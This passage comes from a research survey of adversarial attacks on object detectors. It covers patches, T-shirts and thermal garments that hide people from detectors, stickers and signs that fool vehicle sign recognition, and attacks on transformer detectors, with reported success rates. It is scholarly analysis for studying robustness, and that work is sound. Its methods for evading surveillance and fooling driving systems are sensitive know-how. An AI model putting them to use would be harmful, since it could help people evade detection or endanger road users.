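Stop signs look much alike, but people differ in build, clothes and pose. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, therefore used photographs of many people to compute a patch. Their program pasted the patch onto each detected person with random changes in size, angle and brightness, then adjusted the patch to lower YOLOv2's scores. The loss also favoured smooth patterns and colours that a printer can reproduce.

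Three versions of the attack were tested on new photographs, at a threshold where YOLOv2 found every person in the test when there was no patch. For comparison, a patch of random noise left 87% of these detections. A patch that lowered only the "person" probability left 78%, partly because it tended to make the detector report another class instead. Lowering objectness left 26%, and lowering the product of objectness and the "person" probability left 39%.

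Thys and colleagues also filmed people holding a printed patch about 40 centimetres square. They write that the patch seemed to work quite well if the person held it in the right position, but give no success rate. The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

A T-shirt is harder to use than a flat board because cloth folds as the wearer moves. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, measured how points on a worn shirt shift between video frames and added this warping to the random transformations. Their shirt evaded YOLOv2 74% of the time in digital tests and 57% in physical ones. When they printed the patch by Thys and colleagues on a shirt, it reached only 18%. That patch was designed for a rigid board, so the low rate shows the importance of simulating cloth more than any weakness in the original patch.

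Xu and colleagues also computed shirt patterns to fool both YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN. Averaging the losses of two detectors can produce a pattern that fools one very well and the other hardly at all, so their method gives more weight at each step to the detector that the pattern fools less.

Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, studied how well patches transfer between detectors. If S is a candidate box's raw score, that candidate adds the following to their loss:

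max(S + 1, 0)²

A candidate with a score of 2 adds 9, one with a score of −0.5 adds 0.25, and one below −1 adds nothing. The attack therefore ignores candidates that are already well below the detection threshold, much as DAG drops proposals that the detector already gets wrong.

Wu and colleagues digitally pasted adversarial patches over people in COCO images. As a control, they used a plain grey patch, which hides part of the body but has no adversarial pattern. The scores are average precision for people, in percent.

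| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN with a feature pyramid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| Plain grey | 48.0 | 65.6 | 50.0 |
| Computed on YOLOv2 | 10.7 | 18.1 | 21.5 |
| Computed on this Faster R-CNN | 22.6 | 40.2 | 23.5 |

The YOLOv2 patch worked on all three detectors, and on Faster R-CNN it did slightly better than the patch computed on that detector. Most small digital changes transfer far less well. But covering part of a person with any patch makes the person harder to detect. The grey patch accounts for about 30% of the drop on YOLOv2 and more than half on Faster R-CNN. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2026) uses grey patches as its baseline for this reason. In its digital tests, grey patches alone lowered YOLOv10's AP for people from 59% to 52%.

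Wu and colleagues also tested posters and clothes. They report major differences between digital and physical performance, and attribute them to real-world conditions that the simulation does not capture. The physical results in this field are therefore best compared with digital results from the same study:

| Attack | Detector | Digital success | Physical success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-held patch (Thys and colleagues) | YOLOv2 | 74% of detections removed | video only, no rate |
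| T-shirt (Xu and colleagues) | YOLOv2 | 74% | 57% |
| *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) | YOLOv2 | 87% | up to 100% standing still, up to 77% moving |

The last row supports Xu and colleagues' finding that movement is a large part of the difficulty. It lists the best physical results rather than averages, so it does not show that clothes can work better in reality than in simulation.

A pattern on the front of a shirt is little use against a detector once the wearer turns around. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, found that earlier patches could become drastically less effective when the viewing angle changed. They designed a texture that covers the entire garment, and made T-shirts, skirts and dresses from cloth bearing it.

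Later methods optimise the texture on a 3D model of a person. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes how these methods render the model from many angles, place it in front of different backgrounds and simulate how the cloth stretches. *AdvTiles* (2026) uses 3D rendering to make patterns that look like ordinary camouflage, and reports tests of the finished clothes at various distances and angles.

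Clothing can also hide people from detectors that use thermal cameras, which record heat instead of visible light. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), Zhu, Huang and colleagues designed garments with insulating material that changes how the wearer's body appears to the camera. They used 3D models built from real infrared photographs and varied the heat patterns to reflect different times and places. Against YOLOv9, the physical garments succeeded 80.11% of the time indoors and 76.85% outdoors.

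The drop of about three points outdoors is much smaller than the drop for the 2018 stop signs. Better simulation may explain some of the difference, but thermal images also lack the colours and printing errors that cause trouble for visible patterns.

### Attacks on commercial vehicles

Almost all of these experiments ran a public detector on recorded images. In a car, other software processes the detector's output before the car acts on it, and Eykholt and colleagues left open how attacks would affect a full driving system.

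Researchers ran a few early tests on products. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision (2022)*, a survey, describes an experiment in which markings on the road made Tesla's Autopilot follow a fake lane into oncoming traffic. This attack targeted lane recognition, so it provides little evidence about object detectors. Another group tried a translucent patch against the driver-assistance system of a Tesla Model X.

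Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested attacks on commercial systems that read road signs. Earlier research had generally measured attacks only on academic models. Overall, the attacks succeeded less often on the commercial systems than expected. The team presented the study at NDSS, a computer security conference, in 2025.

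Wang and colleagues identify one likely reason, a feature common in commercial systems that they call spatial memorization. The system keeps a detected sign in memory even if the detector misses it in later frames. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign therefore has to prevent detection during the vehicle's entire approach, while one who wants to make a false sign appear may need to fool the detector only briefly, because the system stores false signs too.

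A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a car records 30 frames as it approaches a sign, one detection is enough for the system to remember it, and the result in each frame is independent of the others. If an attack hides the sign in 90% of frames, the chance that it hides the sign in all 30 is

0.9³⁰ = 0.04, or 4%.

If another attack makes a false sign appear in only 10% of frames, the chance that it works at least once is

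1 − 0.9³⁰ = 0.96, or 96%.

A test that only counts frames would score the first attack at 90% and the second at 10%, even though the second has the greater effect on the car. But neighbouring frames look alike, so failures tend to occur together and hiding attacks work better than this calculation suggests. A system may also require several detections before it stores a sign in memory.

Wang and colleagues developed measures of success that take this memory into account and used them to re-examine earlier attacks. They conclude that, in theory, hiding a sign is always at least as hard as making one appear. They report that the gap in success rates can be 93.8 percentage points or more. They also found that success rates measured on the model alone can differ by about 50 points from those for the whole system.

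A car that remembers signs would almost certainly have registered the stop sign in Eykholt and colleagues' test. Their poster hid the sign from YOLOv2 in 72.5% of outdoor frames, but the detector still found it in the other 59 frames. ShapeShifter's "person" sign might also have failed against such a car, because the detector recognised it as a stop sign in one frame out of 405. The other two ShapeShifter signs were never detected as stop signs during the drive, so memory would not have helped. However, those signs were computed for one public model, and most other detectors could still find them.

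The same reasoning makes false signs more worrying. Eykholt and colleagues tested stickers that made YOLOv2 report stop signs on an office wall and a cupboard. The stickers worked in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video, which would be more than enough for a system with a memory. These tests were preliminary, took place within 10 feet of the stickers, and did not involve a car. Memory could make projected phantom signs more effective in the same way. Some of the researchers behind the NDSS study have since studied patterns that a system mistakes for a real sign but that people consider harmless, in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

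An attacker can also keep a car from detecting a stop sign in much simpler ways. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that putting a bag over the sign or knocking it over takes less effort and no knowledge of machine learning. Signs fall over in the wind or are missing from junctions that should have them, so a self-driving car has to cope with their absence anyway.

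This is a strong objection to treating altered stop signs as a special danger, but it applies less well to the other attacks. Human drivers would notice a bag over a sign and might report it, but a pattern that only a machine detects as a sign could stay in place longer. A car that can handle a missing stop sign may also still fail to detect a pedestrian.

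## Why are detectors often more fragile than classifiers, and when are they not?

Without a defence, classifiers and detectors both fail almost completely under a strong white-box attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, includes one undefended network for comparison, which labels 94.78% of clean test images correctly but none after an attack with a budget of 8. At the same budget, Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, cut the mAP of an undefended SSD detector from 72.1% to 1.5% by attacking its class predictions, and to 0.0% by attacking its boxes. Even a budget of 2 reduced mAP to about 4%.

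Scores this close to zero cannot show which kind of model is more fragile. A difference could still appear in models trained to resist attacks, and in the number of ways a model can fail. A classifier fails by giving the wrong label. In Zhang and Wang's example images, the attacked SSD detector gave wrong labels too, but it also missed a horse and a person and reported a chair that was not there.

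### Accuracy and average precision

Adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples, is the usual way to make a classifier or detector more robust. The table below shows classifiers and detectors trained this way. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of 32 by 32 pixel images with 10 and 100 classes. The results for both are the top entries on the RobustBench leaderboard. The ImageNet average is from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which computed it from the same leaderboard. The detector results are from *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023).

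| Defended model | Score | Budget | Clean (%) | Attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier, CIFAR-10 | accuracy | 8 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| Best classifier, CIFAR-100 | accuracy | 8 | 75.22 | 42.66 |
| Average of 30 classifiers, ImageNet | accuracy | 4 | 73.12 | 46.69 |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | AP50 | 8 | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | AP50 | 4 | 55.4 | 32.4 |

The best ImageNet classifiers do better than the average in the table. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodriguez-Munoz) puts the 2024 state of the art at 56%.

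The detectors score lower under attack than any of the classifiers, but much of that gap may come from the datasets rather than from detection itself. Moving from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 lowers the best score under attack by 31 points, although the task and the image size stay the same. The detection datasets, VOC and COCO, also differ from all three classification datasets in their images and classes.

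Accuracy and AP also measure different things. Accuracy is the share of images a classifier labels correctly. AP gives partial credit when a detector finds some of the objects, and it also depends on how well the boxes fit. The COCO detector's AP under attack is 32.4% at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and 19.0% averaged over COCO's ten thresholds, and neither number is directly comparable to accuracy.

AP can also stay high after a successful attack. Suppose a test set contains 20 pedestrians and an attacker hides the one that matters. If the detector finds the other 19 without mistakes, its AP is still 95%.

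Finally, the detectors faced a weaker attack. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks widely accepted as a reliable test of classifiers. Li and colleagues used PGD with 20 steps instead, because AutoAttack runs slowly on detectors and some of its attacks only suit classification. A stronger attack might lower the detector scores further.

A closer comparison uses the same backbone for both tasks. Li and colleagues took two defended ImageNet classifiers, ConvNeXt-T and the older ResNet-50, which scored 48.8% and 36.4% under AutoAttack. When used as backbones for Faster R-CNN on COCO, they gave AP50 scores of 32.4% and 25.5% under attack. The better classifier produced the better detector, but the detectors' lower scores do not prove that detection is more fragile. An undefended Faster R-CNN scores 62.2% on clean COCO images, so a detector's score under attack would probably be lower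 than a classifier's even if both kept the same share of their clean performance.

Dong, Wei and Lin (2022) argue in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* that the main difference is how much accuracy on clean images a model loses when it is defended. They write that defended classifiers usually lose only a little, whereas a defended SSD lost almost 30 points of mAP, from 77.5% to 48.0%. The 48.0% comes from Zhang and Wang, whose own undefended SSD scored 72.1%, so the loss in their tests was about 24 points.

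Later results show a smaller difference, with defended detectors losing less and defended classifiers losing more than earlier work suggested. Li and colleagues' defended Faster R-CNN lost about 11 points on clean VOC images. Bunzel compared defended classifiers with published scores for undefended networks of exactly the same design, and found average losses of 8.5 points on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, which are larger than Dong and colleagues suggest.

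*A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (Mei, Lian and colleagues, 2023) tested classifiers and detectors on aerial and satellite images. Its results can rank models within each task, but they cannot show which task is more fragile, because the attacks and datasets differed. The classifiers were tested on the AID dataset with small changes to the whole image, and the detectors on DOTA with patches. Every classifier scored below 0.05% under AutoAttack, but the detectors were never tested against that attack.

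No available test therefore cleanly measures the gap between detectors and classifiers. But researchers have suggested several reasons why detectors should be more fragile, and some of these are easier to check.

### Many candidates, shared features

A detector makes many more decisions per image than a classifier. Suppose it makes 1,000 independent decisions and each goes wrong 0.1% of the time. The chance of at least one error is

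1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63, or 63%.

If each decision has a 0.1% chance of error, a classifier that makes one decision per image is wrong in only 0.1% of images. A detector makes many decisions per image, so we should expect more errors from it. This reasoning does not apply to hiding a particular object, because every candidate on that object must fail. If an attack makes each of 20 candidates on a pedestrian fail 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, all 20 fail in 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of images.

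Candidates in a real detector tend to fail together because their scores come from the same feature maps. Two boxes a few pixels apart have almost identical inputs. Suppose the attack corrupts the features around the pedestrian in 90% of images, and all 20 candidates fail whenever it does. Each candidate still fails 90% of the time, but the detector now misses the pedestrian in 90% of images, instead of the 12% expected if the failures were independent.

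Failures that coincide make it easier to hide an object, but they also weaken the argument from 1,000 decisions:

| Event | If failures are independent | If failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of 1,000 decisions fails (each fails 0.1% of the time) | 63% | 0.1% |
| All 20 candidates on one object fail (each fails 90% of the time) | 12% | 90% |

In real detectors, the failures of different candidates are partly correlated. Candidates on the same object share most of their features, so they tend to fail together. Candidates at opposite ends of the image share much less, so a detector still has many separate chances to make a mistake. An attacker can exploit both the shared failures and the separate chances for error.

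The perturbation budget also makes it easier to attack many objects at once. It limits the change to each pixel separately, so an attacker can target a dog on the left of an image and a car on the right almost as strongly as either one alone. The two attacks compete only where the same pixels affect the detection of both objects. A patch, by contrast, has a limited area that must work against every target.

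The number of targets made little difference to how easily Xie and colleagues could fool a model. They had expected detectors to be harder to fool than segmentation networks, which classify each pixel, because an image of 500 by 375 pixels has 187,500 pixels but about 8.8 billion possible boxes. Dense Adversary Generation made a segmentation network and a detector, both with VGG16 backbones, fail on almost everything. The segmentation network's score fell from 65.49% to 4.09%, and the score of the detector, a Faster R-CNN, fell nearly as far on a different metric.

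Other results suggest the backbone matters more to robustness than how a detector generates and selects its boxes. Li and colleagues trained a two-stage detector, an anchor-free one-stage detector, and a detector from the DETR family, all with the same defended ResNet-50 backbone. Their AP50 scores under attack were within 2.5 points of each other. Replacing the backbone with ConvNeXt-T raised each score by 4 to 7 points. If the number of candidates or the use of NMS were the main cause of fragility, the three designs should have differed more.

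### Two tasks on one backbone

A detector has to classify and locate objects, usually with features from the same backbone. Zhang and Wang tested whether an attack on one task also harms the other. They attacked SSD with a one-step method and a budget of 8, aimed at either the classification loss or the localisation loss.

They took their measurements before non-maximum suppression, which uses both scores and positions and so could have mixed classification errors with localisation errors. They measured classification by how often the detector correctly labelled candidates whose initial IoU with a real object was above 0.5, and localisation by the average IoU between predicted and real boxes. Each attack lowered both measures.

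Zhang and Wang attribute this to the shared backbone. An attack on the class label changes features that the detector also uses to place the box. In the complete detector, NMS also links classification and localization, because a wrong class score can cause it to delete a well-placed box.

However, changing a pixel can increase the loss for one task while reducing it for the other. Zhang and Wang compared the gradients of the classification and localisation losses with respect to each pixel value and found that they agreed only partly in direction and also differed in size. Suppose raising one pixel value by 1 increases the classification loss by 1 but lowers the localisation loss by 3. An attack on the sum of the losses would lower that pixel value, which reduces the classification loss. Attacking both tasks at once can therefore be less effective than attacking only one.

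Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On VOC, attacking the classification loss of the defended Faster R-CNN from the table lowered its AP50 to 32.2%, while attacking the localisation loss lowered it to 51.8%. A combined attack, which also adjusted for how often each class appeared, lowered it to 34.4%. On COCO, combined attacks on two other detectors were stronger than attacks on classification alone, but by less than 2 points.

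Dong and colleagues also consider classification the weaker part. In their tests, attacking classification increased the classification loss much more than attacking localisation increased the localisation loss. The two losses use different scales, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself, but Li and colleagues' AP scores support the same conclusion.

Predicting boxes thus gives the attacker a second target, but attacking it is usually less effective. None of these experiments removed the box output and retrained the network as a classifier on the same images, so they do not show how much fragility box prediction adds.

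### Background as a wrong answer

An attacker may be able to make a detector miss an object just by lowering one score, whereas fooling a classifier requires raising some wrong class's score above the correct one's. Suppose an attack reduces the probability of "dog" from 0.90 to 0.40 and spreads the rest over many other classes, none of which rises above 0.15. A classifier still outputs "dog" because that class has the highest probability, but a detector with a confidence threshold of 0.5 outputs nothing.

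Detectors also have to learn to label similar image regions differently, some as "object" and others as "background". Faster R-CNN's proposal network, for example, has to accept an anchor that fits a dog well and reject one that covers only part of it, even though their contents are similar. This might make it easier for an attack to change a candidate's label, but none of the experiments described here tests this directly.

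There is some indirect evidence that detectors are more fragile because they must also separate objects from background. The patch that Thys and colleagues designed to lower objectness hid far more people than the one that lowered only the "person" probability. Li and colleagues sorted the errors of three defended detectors by type and found that attacks caused mainly missed objects and confusion with the background, and less confusion between object classes. A standard ImageNet classifier can't miss an object or confuse it with the background in this way because it has no background class.

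How much a lower score matters depends on the confidence threshold. AP includes low-confidence boxes, so the dog at 0.40 can still count as a correct detection if the evaluator keeps it in the list. A camera system that discards every box below 0.5 would miss the dog, so AP under attack may overstate how many objects such a system still reports.

### Pixels outside the object

A candidate's score also depends on pixels outside its box. Each layer of a convolutional network combines neighbouring positions, so a feature in a deep layer can depend on a large part of the image, and DETR's attention covers the whole feature map. This helps with small or blurred objects, because a grey shape on a road is more likely to be a car than the same shape in the sky. It may also allow an attacker to hide an object without touching it.

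Saha and colleagues showed this with YOLO in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*. They computed patches that overlapped no object of the attacked class but still made the detector miss objects of that class. Limiting the detector's use of context during training made it more resistant to these patches. Zhang and Wang list an earlier attack, BPatch, that also places patches only on the background.

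Mei and colleagues' aerial benchmark tested detectors with patches placed on the targets and outside them. YOLOv5 and YOLOv3 were the two best detectors on clean images, but they came third and fifth in one test with patches on the targets. Neither was in the top five when the patches were outside the targets, and Faster R-CNN came first.

Faster R-CNN's second stage pools features from each proposal, so the area around the proposal may influence it less. However, SSD and RetinaNet also made the top five, and neither pools features this way. The rankings also do not show how large the differences were. The benchmark suggests that some detectors depend more than others on the area around an object, but it does not explain why.

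A classifier also depends on context, since it bases its label on the whole image, and an attacker can influence that label by changing the background. Context therefore does not explain why a detector would be more fragile than a classifier. But because detectors use context, drawing a separate box around each object does not isolate the objects from each other. On a road, an attacker could put a pattern beside a sign, and someone who inspected only the sign would find nothing wrong.

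### Image size

Detectors usually process larger images than classifiers. A common input size for an ImageNet classifier is 224 by 224 pixels, while detectors often use images of about 800 by 1,333. At the same perturbation budget, the attacker can then make a larger total change. If every one of d pixel values changes by ε, the Euclidean size of the change is

‖δ‖₂ = ε · √d

With three colour values per pixel, the smaller image has 150,528 values and the larger one 3,199,200. At a budget of 4 per value, the largest possible change, measured as Euclidean distance, is 4 times the square root of the number of values. That is about 1,552 for the smaller image and 7,155 for the larger one, or about 4.6 times as much.

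Simon-Gabriel and colleagues developed a theory of why this might matter, in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. For a small change, the most an attacker can raise the loss is approximately

increase in loss ≈ ε · (sum of the absolute gradients of all pixel values)

They proved that in many standard networks before training, a typical gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the image grows. The number of gradients grows in proportion to d, so their sum grows as d · 1/√d = √d. By this reasoning, the larger image would be about 4.6 times as vulnerable as the smaller one. In their experiments, the relationship held after training, although stronger regularization, which penalizes certain solutions during training, weakened it.

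The proof covers networks with random initial weights, and a trained network may behave differently. Suppose someone doubles the width and height of every image, and the network's first layer averages each 2-by-2 block of pixels. The image now has four times as many pixels, which doubles the Euclidean limit. But if each pixel value can change by at most 4, so can each average. The rest of the network receives the same range of inputs as before, so the larger image doesn't help the attacker.

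Tests with defended models do not show a clear disadvantage for large images. Singh, Croce and Hein, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that increasing test-image resolution made classifiers more robust. On VOC, Li and colleagues used the same training method for SSD, with images of 300 by 300 pixels, and Faster R-CNN, with images of 1,000 by 600. Under an attack on classification, SSD kept 43% of its clean AP50 and Faster R-CNN kept 46%. The formula predicts the opposite order, but this is only weak evidence against it because the detectors also have different designs.

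The size of the whole image may also overstate how many pixels an attacker can usefully change. A pedestrian 50 pixels wide and 100 high covers 5,000 pixels, about a tenth as many as a 224 by 224 image. If only those pixels affected the detection, the attacker would have fewer useful pixels to change than with a classifier. In practice, the surrounding pixels also affect it, so the effective area is somewhere between the object and the entire image.

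Under attack, detectors also lose the largest share of their accuracy on small objects. Li and colleagues' defended Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone kept 37% of its clean AP on small objects, compared with 55% on large ones, and the other two detectors showed a similar difference. The detectors were already less accurate on small objects, so smaller changes may be enough to push these detections below the threshold.

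### Less data for adversarial training

Adversarial training usually needs more data than ordinary training, and detection datasets are comparatively small. Li and colleagues used 16,551 training images from VOC and 118,287 from COCO, while ImageNet has about 1.2 million. CIFAR-10 images are much smaller, and researchers can add large numbers of generated ones. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) notes that record results on CIFAR-10 relied on 50 million additional images. The best entry on RobustBench in April 2026 used 300 million.

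RobustBench lists several versions of one network, WideResNet-70-16, which suggest how much data can help. These are its accuracies on CIFAR-10 under attack:

| Additional generated images | Year | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 57.14 |
| 1 million | 2021 | 64.20 |
| 100 million | 2021 | 66.10 |
| 50 million | 2023 | 70.69 |

The last version did better than the one before it with half as many generated images, so quantity cannot be the only factor. Its images came from improved generators, and the training methods may also have changed.

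Li and colleagues provide more direct evidence for detectors. They started adversarial training with a backbone already adversarially trained on ImageNet, where earlier researchers had used one trained on clean images. With the optimizer and learning rate unchanged, this raised Faster R-CNN's AP50 on VOC under attack from 19.0% to 29.0%. Adversarial training on VOC alone still fell short of 29.0% when run for ten times as long.

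This suggests that the shortage of data accounts for much of the fragility of defended detectors. But counting images exaggerates the difference between datasets. A COCO image contains about seven labelled objects on average, so COCO's training set has several hundred thousand labelled objects, not far below ImageNet's number of labelled images. Objects in the same photograph share lighting and surroundings, however, so they provide less variety than the same number of separate photographs.

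Extra detection data is also harder to make. A generated image for a classifier needs one label, while a generated street scene needs a correct box around every car and pedestrian. This shortage of data is a practical problem rather than a built-in weakness of detectors. It cannot explain why undefended detectors fail, since undefended classifiers fail just as completely despite being trained on far more data.

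### What the attacker wants

Some properties of detectors make them harder to attack. An object may have dozens of candidate detections, a two-stage detector's proposals move when the image changes, and a feature pyramid processes large and small objects at different levels.

These difficulties matter most when the attacker cannot recompute the changes for each image. As a car drives from 60 metres to 5 metres away from a stop sign, the sign becomes 12 times as wide in the camera image, so a printed pattern has to fool different candidates, probably at several levels of the pyramid, without changing. The altered signs that fooled road-sign classifiers in 2017 did not fool YOLO or Faster R-CNN, partly because the classifiers always received a cropped sign. In a real car, the sign has to be found before it can be classified, so it is fairer to compare a detector with a complete system that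 crops and then classifies.

An attacker who has the model's weights and can edit the image digitally can handle these difficulties much more easily by recomputing the changes after each step. Zhang and Wang's undefended SSD lost most of its mAP within a few steps, so its many candidates provided little protection.

Whether a detector is easier to fool than a classifier therefore depends on what the attacker wants to achieve:

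- **Cause any error.** A detector is usually the easier target, because one missed object, wrong label or false box is enough. A classifier has only one answer to get wrong.
- **Create a false object.** The attacker can choose the most vulnerable of thousands of background candidates. A classifier that has to name one object in every image offers no equivalent.
- **Hide one particular object.** In a white-box digital attack, undefended detectors and classifiers are both so weak that the difference hardly matters. With a printed pattern, the detector is often harder to fool because every candidate has to fail as the view changes.
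- **Give an object a chosen label.** This is generally harder with a detector, because the object may disappear instead of changing class. That could still be useful to an attacker who only wants a car not to see a stop sign.

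## Are newer detectors harder to fool?

Some recent detectors lose little accuracy to attacks computed on older models, but they still fail almost completely against attacks computed on them directly. The safety gained from using a newer detector therefore depends largely on whether an attacker can get its weights or those of a similar model.

### Attacks computed on older models

The 2026 benchmark by Winter and colleagues compares seven detectors under the same conditions. All were trained on COCO and tested on VOC's 2007 test images, with a box counted as correct at an IoU of 0.5. Winter and colleagues chose four attacks with public code:

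- **CAA** changes the labels of objects and exploits context, such as which objects usually appear together. It uses YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN together as surrogates.
- **EBAD** also changes labels. It uses several surrogates and adjusts how much each one contributes by checking the loss of a further model, the "victim". In the benchmark, the victim was itself one of the surrogates.
- **OSFD** distorts a detector's internal features and does not aim for a particular kind of error.
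- **Phantom Sponges** is the universal pattern that adds false boxes and slows NMS.

The benchmark has no recent vanishing attack because none had public code.

*Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces OSFD, an attack that weakens the features that respond most strongly to an object and strengthens those around its edges. For example, if a feature map has a value of 8 on a dog and 1 on the grass beside it, the attack might change these values to 2 and 3, so that later layers receive a stronger signal from the grass than from the dog. OSFD also rotates, resizes and blurs the image while computing the changes, so that they depend less on exact pixel positions. Like TransRPN, it targets features because different detectors may share them even when their outputs have different formats.

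The table shows the percentage of its clean mAP that each detector lost. For example, DINO's loss of 27.3% means that its mAP fell from 89.6% to 65.1%. Each OSFD column is labeled with the model used to compute the attack.

| Detector | Backbone | Clean mAP | CAA | EBAD | OSFD (YOLOv3) | OSFD (Mask R-CNN) | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | DarkNet-53 | 75.8 | 92.1 | 74.5 | 91.3 | 67.3 | 16.0 |
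| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 78.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 88.7 | 18.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 90.7 | 89.8 | 17.2 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 89.8 | 18.4 |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 86.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 99.4 | 10.9 |
| YOLOX | CSPNet | 87.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 76.1 | 19.1 |
| DINO | Swin-L | 89.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 40.2 | 2.3 |

FCOS is a one-stage detector without anchors, and YOLOX is a more recent YOLO model. Mask R-CNN extends Faster R-CNN and here uses a small version of Swin, a transformer backbone. DINO uses a large version of Swin.

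The OSFD attack, computed on YOLOv3, cut mAP by at least 84% on six detectors but by only 27.3% on DINO. The CAA and EBAD attacks barely affected DINO, although CAA's changes to the images were strong enough at this setting to leave visible artefacts. OSFD took 44 seconds per image, compared with 17 for EBAD and 84 for CAA.

Winter and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer poorly from convolutional networks to modern transformers. But DETR, a transformer, lost more accuracy under CAA and EBAD than FCOS, a convolutional detector with the same type of backbone. YOLOX, which has no transformer, lost only 10.6% and 12.1%. The three detectors that resisted these two attacks best were also the three most accurate on clean images, and none had a backbone of the same type as YOLOv3 or Faster R-CNN.

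### Missed objects, wrong names and false boxes

Winter and colleagues also scored localisation and classification separately. Their localisation score, AP_loc, treats all classes as one, so a well-placed "cat" box on a dog still counts as correct. Their classification success ratio (CSR) is the share of real objects that have a well-placed box with the right label. False boxes elsewhere in the image do not affect CSR.

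EBAD reduced YOLOv3's CSR by 51.0% but its AP_loc by only 19.5%, as expected of an attack that changes labels. OSFD computed on YOLOv3 had the opposite effect, leaving it with a CSR of 25.6% and an AP_loc of just 5.2%. If the detector had ranked its correct boxes ahead of the false ones, AP_loc would have been at least 25.6%. Precision averaged at most 5.2 / 25.6, or about 20%, over the first 25.6% of recall, so false boxes outnumbered correct ones by about four to one.

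When Winter and colleagues computed the OSFD attack on Mask R-CNN and applied it to DINO, DINO's mAP fell from 89.6% to 53.6%, but its CSR fell only from 96.9% to about 79%. DINO still found and correctly named about four in five objects, so much of the loss in mAP probably came from false boxes with high confidence. However, CSR may overstate how many objects a working system would report, because its definition sets no minimum confidence.

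### Why DINO's result is hard to interpret

None of the benchmark's attacks were crafted on DINO, whereas some were crafted on each of YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. DINO also differs from the other detectors in several ways. With its large Swin backbone it has about 217 million weights, compared with 48 million for a version with ResNet-50. The benchmark included neither that smaller version nor DETR with a large Swin backbone, so its results cannot separate the effects of DINO's design and backbone.

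The choice of surrogate also made a large difference. OSFD cut DINO's mAP by 15.4% when computed on Faster R-CNN, 27.3% on YOLOv3 and 40.2% on the Mask R-CNN with a Swin backbone. An attack computed on another version of DINO might do better still. A drop of 36 points suggests that the attack transferred at least partly, although Winter and colleagues write that all tested attacks "fail to transfer" to detectors like DINO.

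Attackers have also had more practice with older models. Winter and colleagues note that most attack code depends on old software libraries that do not include recent detectors. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists stronger attacks on modern detectors among the research gaps.

### Attacking the transformers themselves

Attacks computed directly on recent transformers are much more effective. Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, presented the AFOG attack in 2025 and tested it on twelve such detectors. It is a form of projected gradient descent with an extra map that controls how strongly the attack changes each part of the image:

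changed image = Π [ x + A · P ]

Here x is the clean image, P is the pattern of changes and A is the map of strengths. The attack multiplies P by A at each pixel. If P is 4 at two pixels and A is 1.5 at one and 0.5 at the other, the changes are 6 and 2. The projection still limits every change to the budget of about 8. P starts as random noise and A starts at 1 everywhere. At each of ten steps, the attack adjusts both to make the detector's boxes and labels differ more from those on the clean image. Yahn and colleagues found that adding the map made the attack 15.1% more effective on average.

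AFOG also has vanishing and fabrication versions. These are the results for six of the twelve detectors on COCO, with mAP in percent:

| Detector | Weights (millions) | Clean | AFOG | Vanishing | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 40 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| Deformable DETR | 40 | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 48 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 217 | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 |
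| DINO, EVA | 1,037 | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| DETA | 219 | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

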